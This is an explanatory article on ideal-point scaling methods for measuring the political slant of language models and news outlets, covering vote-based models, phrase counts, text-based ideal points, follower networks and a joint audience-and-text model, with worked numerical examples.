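# Measuring the political slant of language models with ideal-point scaling of text and behavioural data

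## What an ideal point is, and what it would mean for a language model to have one

Ideal-point scaling is a family of statistical methods that place political actors on a line according to what they do or say. An actor's ideal point is its estimated position on that line. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the ideal point model in 1985 to infer the positions of US lawmakers from their recorded votes (Gerrish and Blei, *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, 2012). Political scientists have since placed judges, candidates, interest groups and social media users in similar ways, using text, behavioural data (records of what actors do, such as votes or follows), or both. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their answers to political questions can lean left or right.

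US government purchasing rules now give that lean practical consequences. A memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into new contracts for language models. It lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, followed with a contract clause effective from 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most of the memo's language on unbiased AI but lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Hickok (2026)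 criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves, which is one reason to want a measure that outsiders can run.

### The basic model

Ideal-point models start from a table with one row for each lawmaker and one column for each bill. Gerrish and Blei print part of such a table from the US Senate of 2005–06. The Republican Mitch McConnell voted yes on all five bills shown, while the Democrat Patrick Leahy voted yes on one. Olympia Snowe's vote on one bill is missing, which is common and does little harm. Another Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, voted the same way as McConnell on all five. A model fitted to these votes alone would put her and McConnell at the same point, and it takes many more votes to distinguish them.

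The standard model turns positions into probabilities:

P(actor i votes yes on item j) = σ(α_j + η_j x_i)

Here x_i is the position of actor i, η_j is the loading of item j, which measures how strongly the vote on that item depends on position, and α_j measures how popular the item is regardless of position. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Take a bill with α = 0 and η = 2. An actor at +1 votes yes with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and an actor at −1 with probability σ(−2), or 0.12. Other values of α and η give bills of quite different kinds:

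| Kind of bill | α | η | P(yes) at +1 | P(yes) at 0 | P(yes) at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive, favoured on the positive side | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Divisive, favoured on the negative side | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weakly related to position | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Popular with nearly everyone | 3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Each bill also has a cut point at −α_j/η_j, the position where an actor is equally likely to vote yes or no. The popular bill in the last row has a cut point of −1.5, so even an actor at −1 will probably vote for it.

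Estimation uses the formula to infer an actor's position from its votes. Suppose an unknown actor votes yes on three bills of the first kind. The probability of that record is 0.88 cubed, about 0.68, if the actor is at +1, and about 0.002 if the actor is at −1. The record therefore favours +1 by roughly 400 to 1. If the actor had voted yes twice and no once, the odds would fall to about 7 to 1. In real data the α's and η's are unknown too, so fitting the model means finding values of the positions, α's and η's that together make the whole table probable. An unbroken run of yes votes would push the estimate towards infinity, because a position further out always fits such a record a little better. Bayesian versions of the model prevent this by giving each position a prior, a distribution assumed before seeing any votes, usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

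Lawmakers' positions on a single line explain much of the voting in the US Congress. Gerrish and Blei fitted a one-line model to the House of Representatives of 2009–10, and it correctly reproduced 98% of the votes used in the fit. It reproduced only 83.3% of the votes of Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights, and 80.0% of those of Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed foreign military engagements. Both men voted consistently within a given area of policy, but their place among their colleagues changed from one area to the next. A single line places such people near the middle. Gerrish and Blei's own model lets a lawmaker's position shift with the subject of the bill. On a resolution honouring the national service programme AmeriCorps, the one-line model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong.

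A score near the middle can belong to an actor with moderate views on everything or to one with strong views that cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models show the second pattern.

### Anchors, and what the line is about

The votes do not determine the numerical values of the positions. Adding 5 to every position and subtracting 5η_j from every α_j leaves each probability unchanged, as does doubling every position and halving every loading. Reversing the signs of all positions and loadings also has no effect. An actor at −1 facing a bill with a loading of −2 votes yes with probability 0.88, just like an actor at +1 facing a loading of +2. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, list these invariances to translation,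 scale and reflection among the standard difficulties of the method.

Analysts settle the origin, unit and direction of a scale with anchors, which are actors or items whose position or direction they fix in advance. Fixing two actors at, say, −1 and +1 settles all three. A normal prior settles the origin and unit more loosely, but it leaves the direction open because it is symmetric around zero. Aldahoul and colleagues, who scaled language models together with justices of the US Supreme Court, fixed the conservative Antonin Scalia on the positive side and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side.

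A score of 0.5 from one fit is not comparable to a 0.5 from another unless something ties the scales together, such as shared actors or shared items. Zero has no political meaning either. Under the usual prior, it lies near the average of the actors in the data, so adding fifty conservative legislators would move it.

Anchors fix the direction of a line but do not make it political. The fitting procedure finds the contrast that best accounts for the data, and a person then names it. In *Text-Based Ideal Points*, Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020) estimated positions from the words of US senators' speeches, without using party labels or votes. The line ran from Bernie Sanders through Susan Collins to Mitch McConnell, largely separated the parties, and was close to the line that votes produce. That is good evidence for calling its ends liberal and conservative. When they applied the same model to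 tweets by the candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, the line ran from progressive to moderate. They had no votes to compare it with, so that label rests on their reading of the results.

Political scientists have long argued about this habit. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) quotes John Gerring's complaint about researchers "slapping a term onto a set of empirical findings" with little thought for what the term already meant. The complaint applies especially to language models, which can differ from one another in ways that legislators do not. Some decline political questions more often than others, and some are sensitive to the order of the options. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a version of Mistral Nemo that had not been trained to work as an assistant, because it chose "Support" on every survey question when that option came first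 and "Oppose" on every one when the order was reversed. If enough models behaved like that, the main line in the data could reflect refusal or option order. The analyst has to check which items have large loadings, and whether actors of known politics fall where they should, before calling the line left–right.

### Slant, ideology and bias

The literature on language models uses these three words almost interchangeably, although they make claims of different strength.

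Slant is the left–right lean of what an outlet or model produces, whether or not that lean reflects inner beliefs. A newspaper's slant can come from its owner's convictions or from its readers', and the measured lean would be the same in either case.

The term "ideology" usually means more than an ideal point, though scholars have never agreed how much more. O'Hagan and Schein report that Gerring catalogued hundreds of definitions. Quantitative researchers have mostly avoided the dispute by treating ideology as a scale on which a person's position predicts some recorded behaviour. In ordinary use, however, the term suggests a set of beliefs that are consistent with one another, and there are known reasons why people's beliefs might be. Aldahoul and colleagues list the discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a social group, and the damage to one's reputation from appearing inconsistent.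 None of these applies to a language model. Any consistency it shows comes from its training data, the structure that the network learned from them, and the later training that shapes its answers. Aldahoul and colleagues use the phrase "LLM ideology" only as shorthand for regularities in behaviour.

Bias is the hardest of the three words to justify. In statistics it means the gap between an estimate and the truth, so political bias ought to mean the gap between a model's output and political neutrality. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term because nobody has defined neutrality well enough to measure a distance from it. Neutrality could mean the position of the median voter, the midpoint between two parties, the balance of expert opinion, or an even-handed account of each side. These standards differ, and voting data cannot show which one is right.

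A model's position relative to named actors can be measured without defining a neutral point. Given the items and the method, it is either true or false that a model's answers put it between two particular senators, or to the left of most voters in a survey. The choice of senators or voters does introduce a standard to some extent, because the same answers can look moderate beside one group and partisan beside another. But readers can see the comparison group and replace it, whereas a bare score for "bias" leaves the choice of standard unstated.

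This distinction matters to government buyers. OMB asks for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily access them. In its memo, OMB suggests evidence such as tests with paired prompts on political topics, but does not set a scale or threshold. An ideal point could tell an agency where a product's answers fall among American politicians or voters. The agency would still have to decide which position counts as neutral, and the estimate could not show what the developer intended.

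### A position for a language model

O'Hagan and Schein describe a language model as a probability distribution over the next word given the words so far. Software draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A model's answer depends on the prompt, which includes the user's question and often instructions that the company running the service has placed before it. It also depends on the version, since developers retrain and replace models, sometimes without changing the product name. The same prompt can produce different answers because the software draws words at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software picks the most probable word each time, which makes answers much more repeatable but does not guarantee identical ones.

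A legislator casts one recorded vote on a bill, and political scientists generally assume that a legislator's outlook is fairly steady. A language model, however, has a separate distribution of answers for every combination of version, prompt and settings, so calling an estimate "the model's ideal point" leaves out most of what determines the number.

Aldahoul and colleagues deal with this by defining the position through behaviour. When researchers put political questions to a model repeatedly, the answers form fairly stable patterns, and those patterns can be located in the same space that political scientists use for people. They point out that the study of legislators has always worked this way, since a voting record is also a pattern of expressed positions and gives no direct view of belief. The difference is that the pattern is conditional. In their words a model has "a family of conditional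 response distributions", and each estimate describes one member of that family: a given version, at a given date, told to answer as a voter, a justice or a member of the House. In the notation used above, the position needs a second subscript:

P(model m answers yes to item j under condition c) = σ(α_j + η_j x_mc)

Suppose a model scores −0.4 when told to answer as a member of the House and −0.9 when given no role. Neither score is a distorted measurement of a truer one. A researcher who wants a single figure can average over conditions, but must first specify the conditions and their weights. An average over the prompts that ordinary users write would measure something different from an average over survey items, and the spread around either average is part of the result.

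A model told to act as a member of the House may respond as members typically do, which may differ from what it would tell a citizen who asks about the same bill. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore repeated their survey questions without the role and with other wordings. How much such changes shift a model's position has to be measured, and it can differ between models.

Estimating a model's position on the line requires its answers to many different questions. A researcher can put the same question to a model a hundred times, which nobody can do with a senator's vote, but this only shows more precisely how often the model answers yes to that question. Even if the model answers yes every time, those answers fill only one column of the table and leave its position uncertain.

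Putting people and language models on one line requires a further assumption, which statisticians call measurement invariance, that each item relates to position in the same way for every group compared. In the formula, this means that senators and language models share the same α_j and η_j. There is reason to doubt that this always holds. A senator may oppose a bill she likes because her party's leaders asked her to, or because of an amendment that the official summary leaves out. A language model's answer depends on its training and on the description in the prompt. Where such differences are large, a model and a senator with the same score may differ greatly in how they would answer the next question.

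## Measuring slant from text alone and from audience data alone

Newspapers and websites have no voting records, so researchers need other evidence to place them on a political scale. Some compute a text indicator, a noisy measure of an outlet's slant based on its words alone. Others use behavioural data on the people around an outlet, such as those who follow it, comment on its stories or write for it. Both approaches work well enough to be widely used, but they tend to fail in different ways.

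### Counting partisan phrases

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the news pages of US daily newspapers with speeches in Congress. Their example is the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. Its opponents coined the name "death tax", and Republicans trained their members to say it. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times printed it 1.3 times as often.

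Their index extends this comparison to 1,000 phrases, which they choose by a fixed rule. The Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say, contains millions of two- and three-word phrases, and many are useless for judging a newspaper. "Yield the remainder of my time" is common in Congress, especially from the majority party, but newspapers almost never print it. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore drop phrases that are very rare or very common in newspapers. From the rest they keep the 500 phrases of each length with the highest values of Pearson's χ², a statistic that measures how unevenly the two parties use a phrase. If the phrase is rare and the parties speak equally much, χ² is close to

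(R − D)² / (R + D)

where R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic uses. "Death tax" scores about 272. A phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat ever said scores 1. Ranking phrases by the plain ratio of R to D would put that accident at the top of the list.

The next step links each phrase to politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro measure a member's ideology by the share of the vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase p they run a regression across members, which gives an intercept a_p and a slope b_p. The slope is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more. Newspaper n then gets the score

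ŷ_n = Σ b_p (f_pn − a_p) / Σ b_p²

where f_pn is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases that the newspaper printed, and both sums run over the 1,000 phrases.

Suppose the list held only the two tax phrases, and the regressions gave "death tax" an intercept of −0.3 and a slope of 1.2, and "estate tax" an intercept of 1.3 and a slope of −1.2 (these four numbers are invented). "Death tax" made up 7% of the Washington Post's uses of the two phrases and 43% of the Washington Times's. The formula gives 0.31 for the Post and 0.61 for the Times. On this evidence, the Post's wording resembles that of a member of Congress whose district gave Bush 31% of the vote, and the Times's resembles that of a member whose district gave him 61%.

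Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers, which together had 74% of US daily circulation. They also applied the formula to members of Congress, where they could check the results. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bush vote. Squaring that correlation implies that about 37% of the variation in the scores reflects ideology and 63% is noise. They take the same split as a rough guide for newspapers. Among the papers with enough data, the index had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings by users of the website Mondo Times. They did not expect a close match, because most papers had only a few ratings and the raters were judging opinion pages as well as news.

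More text would average out some of this noise, but not the errors that come from a newspaper's subject matter. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the Chicago Defender, a newspaper founded for Black readers, because its score lay more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Much of that score came from the phrase "African American", which is a strong sign of a liberal speaker in Congress but in the Defender mostly reflects whom the paper writes about. Other phrases can also reflect subject matter. "Rosa Parks" is among the most Democratic phrases and "Grand Ole Opry", the name of a country music show in Nashville, is among the most Republican, so covering local entertainment moves a Nashville paper's score to the right.

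The filter for procedural language also missed some procedural phrases. "Pass the bill" and "urge support" count as Republican, and "change the rules" counts as Democratic. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2005, and these phrases probably reflect that control as much as any conservative outlook.

### A version for many parties

The two-party comparison does not apply directly to countries with several large parties. Garz, Sörensen and Stone (2020), in *Partisan selective engagement*, adapted it to 84 German news outlets on Facebook. They compared the language of all 2,042,415 posts the outlets published between January 2012 and June 2017 with the parties' election programmes. This gave each outlet a separate distance to each of nine parties.

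The measure is cosine distance. It turns each text into a list of word frequencies, treats the list as an arrow in space, and subtracts the cosine of the angle between two arrows from 1. In a vocabulary of two words, "climate" and "tax", suppose one party's programme uses them 80 and 20 times, another's uses them 20 and 80 times, and an outlet uses them 60 and 30 times. The outlet's distance is 0.02 to the first party and 0.35 to the second. Doubling all the outlet's counts would leave both distances unchanged, which is useful when one outlet publishes 2,154 posts and another 92,955.

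The nine distances can reflect disagreements that have little to do with left and right, such as the religious–secular divide. To get a single left–right score, an analyst needs the parties' own positions from another source. *Media Bias and Polarization through the Lens of a Markov Switching Latent* (Casarin, Peruzzi and Steel, 2023) uses a survey of political scientists.

Garz and colleagues used the index to study 1,115 posts about politicians whom prosecutors wanted to charge and who stood to lose their parliamentary immunity. A post received 89% more likes for each additional standard deviation of distance between the outlet and the accused politician's party. One would expect this pattern if the distances track politics and readers enjoy bad news about the other side, so the result gives the measure some indirect support.

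It does not remove the problem of subject matter. In the example above, an outlet that attacks climate policy every day uses the word "climate" as often as one that campaigns for it, so both score close to the first party.

### Comparing wording within a topic

The text-based ideal point model of Vafa and colleagues is an attempt to separate the choice of subject from the choice of words. It assumes that the number of times word v appears in document d follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with the mean

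Σ_k θ_dk β_kv exp(x_a η_kv)

The sum runs over topics k, which the model finds in the texts by itself. θ_dk is the amount of topic k in the document, β_kv is how common the word is in that topic when the author's ideal point x_a is 0, and η_kv is the word's loading within the topic.

Suppose a centrist's speech on gun control is expected to contain the word "violence" twice, and the word has a loading of −0.7. The expected count is then 2 × e^0.7, or about four, for an author at −1, and about one for an author at +1. The word "gun" has a loading near 0, so its expected count is about the same for everyone who talks about guns to the same extent. In the model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to Senate speeches, "background checks" and "loophole" became more frequent towards the liberal end of the gun topic, and "constitutional rights" and "due process" towards the conservative end. On immigration,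 "dreamers" was more frequent towards the liberal end and "amnesty" towards the conservative end.

The logarithm of β_kv exp(x_a η_kv) is log β_kv + x_a η_kv, which has the same form as the expression inside the vote model. So each word in each topic works rather like a bill, with its own popularity and loading.

A senator who talks about guns all year has large values of θ for that topic, but this alone does not move the ideal point. The Chicago Defender might be less of an outlier under this model if it found a topic for the news the paper covers and other authors in the data wrote about that topic too. Vafa and colleagues tested the model on three sessions of Senate speeches. Its estimates were closer to the senators' vote-based positions than those from Wordfish and Wordshoal, two older models based on word counts. Wordfish treats all the text as about one issue, and Wordshoal needs someone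 to sort the speeches by debate beforehand.

As with votes, the main contrast in wording need not be political. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) gives the toy example of the question "What do y'all think about Biden?", which expresses no opinion. But "y'all" is more common in the American South, where voters tend to view Joe Biden less favourably, so a model that relies on which words occur together may treat the word as a sign of hostility to him. Linguists call this kind of variation register when it depends on the occasion and dialect when it depends on the speaker. It could matter a good deal when comparing tabloids with broadsheets, or people with chatbots.

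### Language models as scorers of political text

Word counts also discard the order of words. "Background checks work" and "background checks do not work" have nearly the same counts. Language models can consider the whole sentence, and researchers now often use them to score texts that people wrote. In the simplest version, the researcher gives the model a text and asks for a number, say from 0 for extreme left to 100 for extreme right. The model can return no score if the text is not political. A party manifesto's score is the average over its sentences, and a politician's score is the average over a sample of posts.

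Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, note that earlier work found strong correlations between such scores and human judgements for some concepts. Their own tests were less encouraging about the numbers themselves. They used three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers for fear of immigration, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding. The tests are relevant to slant only for what they show about how language models produce numbers, because none of the three concepts is a left–right scale.

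The five prompted models, all from the Llama and Qwen families of 2024, tended to give the same few scores repeatedly. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models favoured different scores, and they agreed with one another only moderately at best, even within a family. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would have to test that. Bunched scores can still put texts roughly in the right order, but they are a poor basis for statements about distance, such as that one outlet is twice as far from the centre as another.

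Licht and colleagues compared several remedies. One is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and not just the most likely answer. If it gives 5 a probability of 0.1, 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the plain score is 6 and the weighted average is 6.2. Another is to have the model pick the more extreme of two texts, many times over, and then fit the Bradley–Terry model:

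P(text i wins against text j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

A text whose score z is one unit higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons. Comparing texts in pairs takes more work than scoring each one separately, because 1,000 texts form 499,500 pairs, but a sample of pairs is enough.

Pairwise comparison beat plain scores, and the weighted average beat both. The weighted average helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger Llama model often did. With about 1,000 pairs labelled by people, training a much smaller model can match or beat prompting a large one. For a study of slant, the researcher would first have to pay people to judge texts, but could also check the scores against their judgments.

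Burnham avoids numerical scores altogether. His method, Semantic Scaling, splits texts into short documents and has a language model decide whether each one supports a given statement, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans." The result is a table of counts with one row per author and one column per stance. An ideal-point model then turns the counts into positions:

x_ij ~ Binomial(y_i, σ(δ_j + α_j θ_i))

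Here y_i is the number of documents by author i, x_ij is the number of those that express stance j, and θ_i is the author's position. As in the vote model, each stance has an intercept δ_j and a loading α_j. Suppose support for stricter gun laws has an intercept of −2 and a loading of −1. An author at −1 who writes 200 documents would be expected to express this stance in about 54 of them, and an author at +1 in about 9.

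The total y_i corrects for large differences in how often people post. A moderate who writes all day may produce more conservative documents than a committed conservative who writes once a week, and raw counts would rank the two in the wrong order.

The choice of total also determines whether the topics an author writes about affect their estimated position. If the total is all of an author's documents, a person who rarely mentions guns gets a low count for both support and opposition. Burnham prefers this total because he thinks what people choose to talk about can be ideological. He also gives an alternative that counts only the documents on that topic, so that only stance matters. The alternative seems safer for news outlets, which often cover a subject because something happened. A local paper's estimated position should not change because it reported on a mass shooting in its town.

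In Burnham's tests on members of Congress, Semantic Scaling recovered the main dimension found in their votes. It also lets researchers choose which stances to measure, so they can separate policy views from feelings about the parties. Word-count models cannot do this because they use any differences in wording. Semantic Scaling still needs a language model that labels stances without political bias, and a biased labeller could share the slant of the texts it labels.

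In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) directly compare phrase counts with language-model classifiers. They rebuilt the Gentzkow–Shapiro phrase list from the 2021 Congressional Record, used it to score about 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, and compared the results with the scores from seven classifiers. All seven relationships were positive and statistically significant, but almost any relationship would be significant with that many observations. The share of variance explained ranged from 0.000001 to 0.000986. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.001 to 0.03, so the phrase score for a single comment is almost unrelated to the classifiers' scores.

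Text length is probably a large part of the reason. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, while the median Reddit comment in this study has 21 words. At least half of the comments have a slant score of exactly zero, most likely because they contain none of the phrases. The new list is also flawed, because "federal income tax" appears under both parties. The classifiers make mistakes too, and the comparison cannot show whether the slant scores or the classifiers are more at fault.

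Wang and colleagues mainly use the scores to compare averages over large groups of comments before and after the release of ChatGPT. Random errors largely cancel in these averages, but changes in how people write do not. Comments by infrequent users became about three words longer after the release, relative to the same months a year earlier, and longer comments have more chances to include a listed phrase. Those users' scores also moved furthest from the centre. Some of that movement may be real, but a phrase index would show some of it even if nobody's politics had changed.

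### Positions from who follows whom

Audience data are informative about an outlet's slant only to the extent that people prefer outlets they agree with. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that US newspaper readers do. Within a local market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in postal districts where Republicans received a larger share of political donations. Across markets, the politics of potential readers explained roughly 20% of the variation in measured slant. If 63% of that variation is noise, readers' politics account for about half of the rest. That is a strong connection, but an outlet's slant can still differ considerably from its audience's politics.

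Pablo Barberá's model, published in 2015, uses this preference to place Twitter users and the politicians they follow on one line. The probability that user i follows account j is

σ(α_j + β_i − γ(x_i − φ_j)²)

where x_i is the user's position and φ_j the account's. The term α_j allows for the fame of the account, β_i for how many political accounts the user tends to follow, and γ for how much distance matters. With γ = 1 and α_j + β_i = −1, a user follows an account at the same position with probability 0.27. The probability is 0.12 if they are one unit apart and 0.007 if they are two units apart.

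In the vote model, an actor further to the right is always more likely to vote yes on a bill with a positive loading. In Barberá's model, a user is most likely to follow an account whose position matches their own, so a far-right user may be just as unlikely as a moderate liberal to follow a moderate conservative.

Burnham calls the resulting scores the leading way to estimate the ideology of Twitter users. But when these scores differed from those of Semantic Scaling, which uses text, he found that human judges tended to agree with Semantic Scaling.

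Fitting Barberá's model is slow because unknown values must be estimated for every user and every account. He and his colleagues later replaced it with correspondence analysis, an older technique that needs only one matrix calculation. This technique compares the observed table of follows with the table expected if users chose accounts only in proportion to the accounts' popularity. It then finds the line that explains as much of the difference between the two tables as possible.

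The table below uses seven invented readers and three invented outlets. A 1 means the reader has commented on the outlet's stories. The last column gives each reader's position on the main dimension from correspondence analysis, where negative scores are on the left.

| Reader | Left Daily | National News | Right Post | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.64 |
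| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reader 1 accounts for two of the 13 comments, each on a different outlet, and Left Daily receives four. If politics played no part, the expected entry for this reader and Left Daily would be 2 × 4 / 13, or 0.62. The observed entry is 1. For Right Post, the expected entry is also 0.62, but the observed entry is 0. Correspondence analysis divides each gap between observed and expected values by the square root of the expected value, then finds the main pattern in the results. Here, that pattern separates Left Daily, at −1.27, from Right Post, at 1.27, with National News at 0. Each reader's position is the average of the positions of the outlets they comment on.

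The table doesn't show whether Reader 7 is a centrist with wide tastes or a partisan who argues under the other side's articles. National News's position is similarly ambiguous. It is at 0 because it draws readers equally from both sides, which could be because it is moderate or because it is so prominent that both sides read it anyway. A politician with extreme views who is famous enough to attract opponents as followers will also be placed closer to the middle, and that position can change whenever the mix of followers changes.

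### From readers to a network of outlets

Large studies often do not keep the table of readers, which can have millions of rows. They convert it into an audience-duplication network, in which the weight of the link between two outlets is the number of people who engage with both. If B is the reader-by-outlet table, the network is

A = B′B

where B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. To find the entry for two outlets, multiply their columns together reader by reader and add up the products. Left Daily and National News both have a 1 for readers 1, 2 and 7, so their link has weight 3. The whole table shrinks to this:

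| | Left Daily | National News | Right Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Daily | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| National News | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Right Post | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each diagonal entry is the size of an outlet's audience, and the other entries are the links between outlets. Casarin and colleagues build such networks from Facebook comments on European news pages.

The conversion loses information. Reader 7 adds 1 to each of the three links, but three readers who each comment on a different pair of outlets would add the same amounts. A person who comments on 20 outlets adds to 190 links, and a model that treats those links as 190 independent pieces of evidence will understate the uncertainty in its results.

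In 2002, Peter Hoff, Adrian Raftery and Mark Handcock proposed a latent-space model for estimating positions from a network. It gives each member of the network an unobserved position and makes a link less likely the further apart two members are. If outlet 1 is within 0.2 of outlet 2, and outlet 2 is within 0.3 of outlet 3, then outlets 1 and 3 cannot be more than 0.5 apart. Under the model, two outlets that each share many readers with a third should therefore also share many with each other, as they usually do in real networks.

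Audience-duplication networks have counts as links, so Casarin and colleagues model the expected number of shared commenters between outlets i and j. With the scale fixed, and leaving out changes over time, its logarithm is

α_i + α_j − (x_i − x_j)²

The α terms account for popularity, because large outlets share many readers with every other outlet. The formula predicts about 50 shared commenters for two small outlets with α = 2 each whose positions are 0.3 apart, and also about 50 for two large outlets with α = 3 each whose positions are 1.45 apart. Without the α terms, the two pairs would look equally close. When outlets in a network differ greatly in size, leaving these terms out can make the estimated positions reflect popularity rather than politics.

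Outlets share writers as well as readers. In *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media*, Hagar, Wachs and Horvát (2021) built a network from shared writers. They started with 131,860 articles from 14 US outlets and kept those by people who had written for at least two of the outlets. Business Insider was excluded because it shared no writers with the others. That left 6,032 articles by 368 writers at 13 outlets. They then turned the writer-by-outlet table into a network in the same way that B was turned into A.

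To account for outlet size, Hagar and colleagues shuffled the connections between writers and outlets to create 10,000 random networks. They kept a link between two outlets only if the observed number of shared writers was well above what the random networks produced. The outlets then fell into distinct clusters. They compared these clusters with groupings by audience size, income, age and region, by the outlet's main medium, and by political leaning, and found that political leaning matched best.

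Thirteen outlets is a small sample, and it includes several with well-known politics, such as Breitbart and Talking Points Memo. The measure of political leaning also came from an audience, as the average self-reported politics of the Facebook users who shared each outlet's articles. So the finding is that writers and audiences sort outlets in similar ways. Shared writers have one advantage as evidence, because an editor has to accept an article, whereas anyone can leave a comment. But about a quarter of the 368 writers were activists, think tank staff, commentators or politicians, and a network of ordinary reporters might be less political.

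### Shared audiences that have little to do with politics

Where people live also affects which outlets share readers. A liberal and a conservative newspaper in the same city may have more readers in common than two liberal newspapers at opposite ends of the country. If a dataset contains many local outlets, the line that best explains the network may run from north to south, or from one language community to another. The α terms do not correct for this because they adjust for the size of each outlet, not for what a particular pair has in common.

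Ownership raises the same difficulty. Newspapers in one group can advertise each other, sell joint subscriptions and reprint each other's stories, so they come to share readers and writers. Yet Gentzkow and Shapiro found little sign that owners impose a common slant. The owner's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in measured slant, too little to distinguish from zero. An audience model could therefore place two papers with the same owner close together even if their coverage leans in different directions.

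Before calling the network's main dimension political, it is sensible to compare the network with region, as Hagar and colleagues did, and with ownership. Adding text can also help, because fame does not change an outlet's vocabulary and sister papers may still word the news differently. Text helps less when it is misleading in the same way as the audience data. A regional newspaper has regional readers and covers regional subjects, so its audience and its phrases can both set it apart from the national press for reasons unrelated to left and right.

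## A joint model of shared audiences and text, step by step

Joint scaling estimates one set of positions from two or more kinds of data. Casarin, Peruzzi and Steel (2025), in *Media Bias and Polarization*, do this for news outlets in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They use data on who commented on the outlets' Facebook pages in 2015 and 2016, and the words of the outlets' posts. Their estimates agree fairly well with the public's view of which outlets lean left or right. The agreement seems to come mostly from the audience data, because the text was clearly related to the estimated positions in only one of the four countries.

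### Two equations with one position in common

The first equation describes the audience. The number of commenters that outlets i and j share follows a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of its mean is the earlier formula with a coefficient β added:

log λ_ij = α_i + α_j − β(x_i − x_j)²

As before, α stands for popularity and x for position. The new coefficient measures how quickly shared audiences shrink as outlets move apart.

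The second equation describes the text indicator L_i, which runs from 0 for extreme left to 1 for extreme right and compares an outlet's posts with those of political parties. It follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with the mean

μ_i = σ(γ0 + γ1 x_i)

Here σ is the logistic function from the vote model, and γ1 is the loading of the text indicator. The precision φ measures how closely the scores cluster around their mean.

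The table shows what the two equations predict for an outlet at various positions when α = 2 for both outlets, β = 1, γ0 = 0 and γ1 = 1.

| Position of outlet 1 | Expected commenters shared with an outlet at 0 | Expected text score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 20 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 43 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

Because the distance is squared, a small gap between outlets barely lowers the expected number of shared commenters, but a large gap lowers it a lot. The expected number is about 43 for outlets 0.5 apart and only one for outlets 2 apart. The middle column is symmetric around 0, while the text score rises steadily from left to right.

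Suppose these two outlets share 20 commenters, and outlet 2 is known to be at 0. That count is roughly 1,700 times as probable if the outlets are 1 apart as if they are 0.5 apart, but it is equally probable whether outlet 1 is at −1 or at +1. Suppose outlet 1 also has a text score of 0.6, and the precision φ is 20. That score is about 42 times as likely if outlet 1 is at +1 as if it is at −1, so the count and the score together place outlet 1 near +1.

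With a loading of 0.1 instead of 1, the same text score would favour +1 by only 1.5 to 1. With a loading of 0, the expected score would be 0.5 at every position, so the text would carry no information about the outlet's position. In a network of dozens of outlets, the links to the other outlets usually determine which side of outlet 2 the first outlet is on, so the text adds less information.

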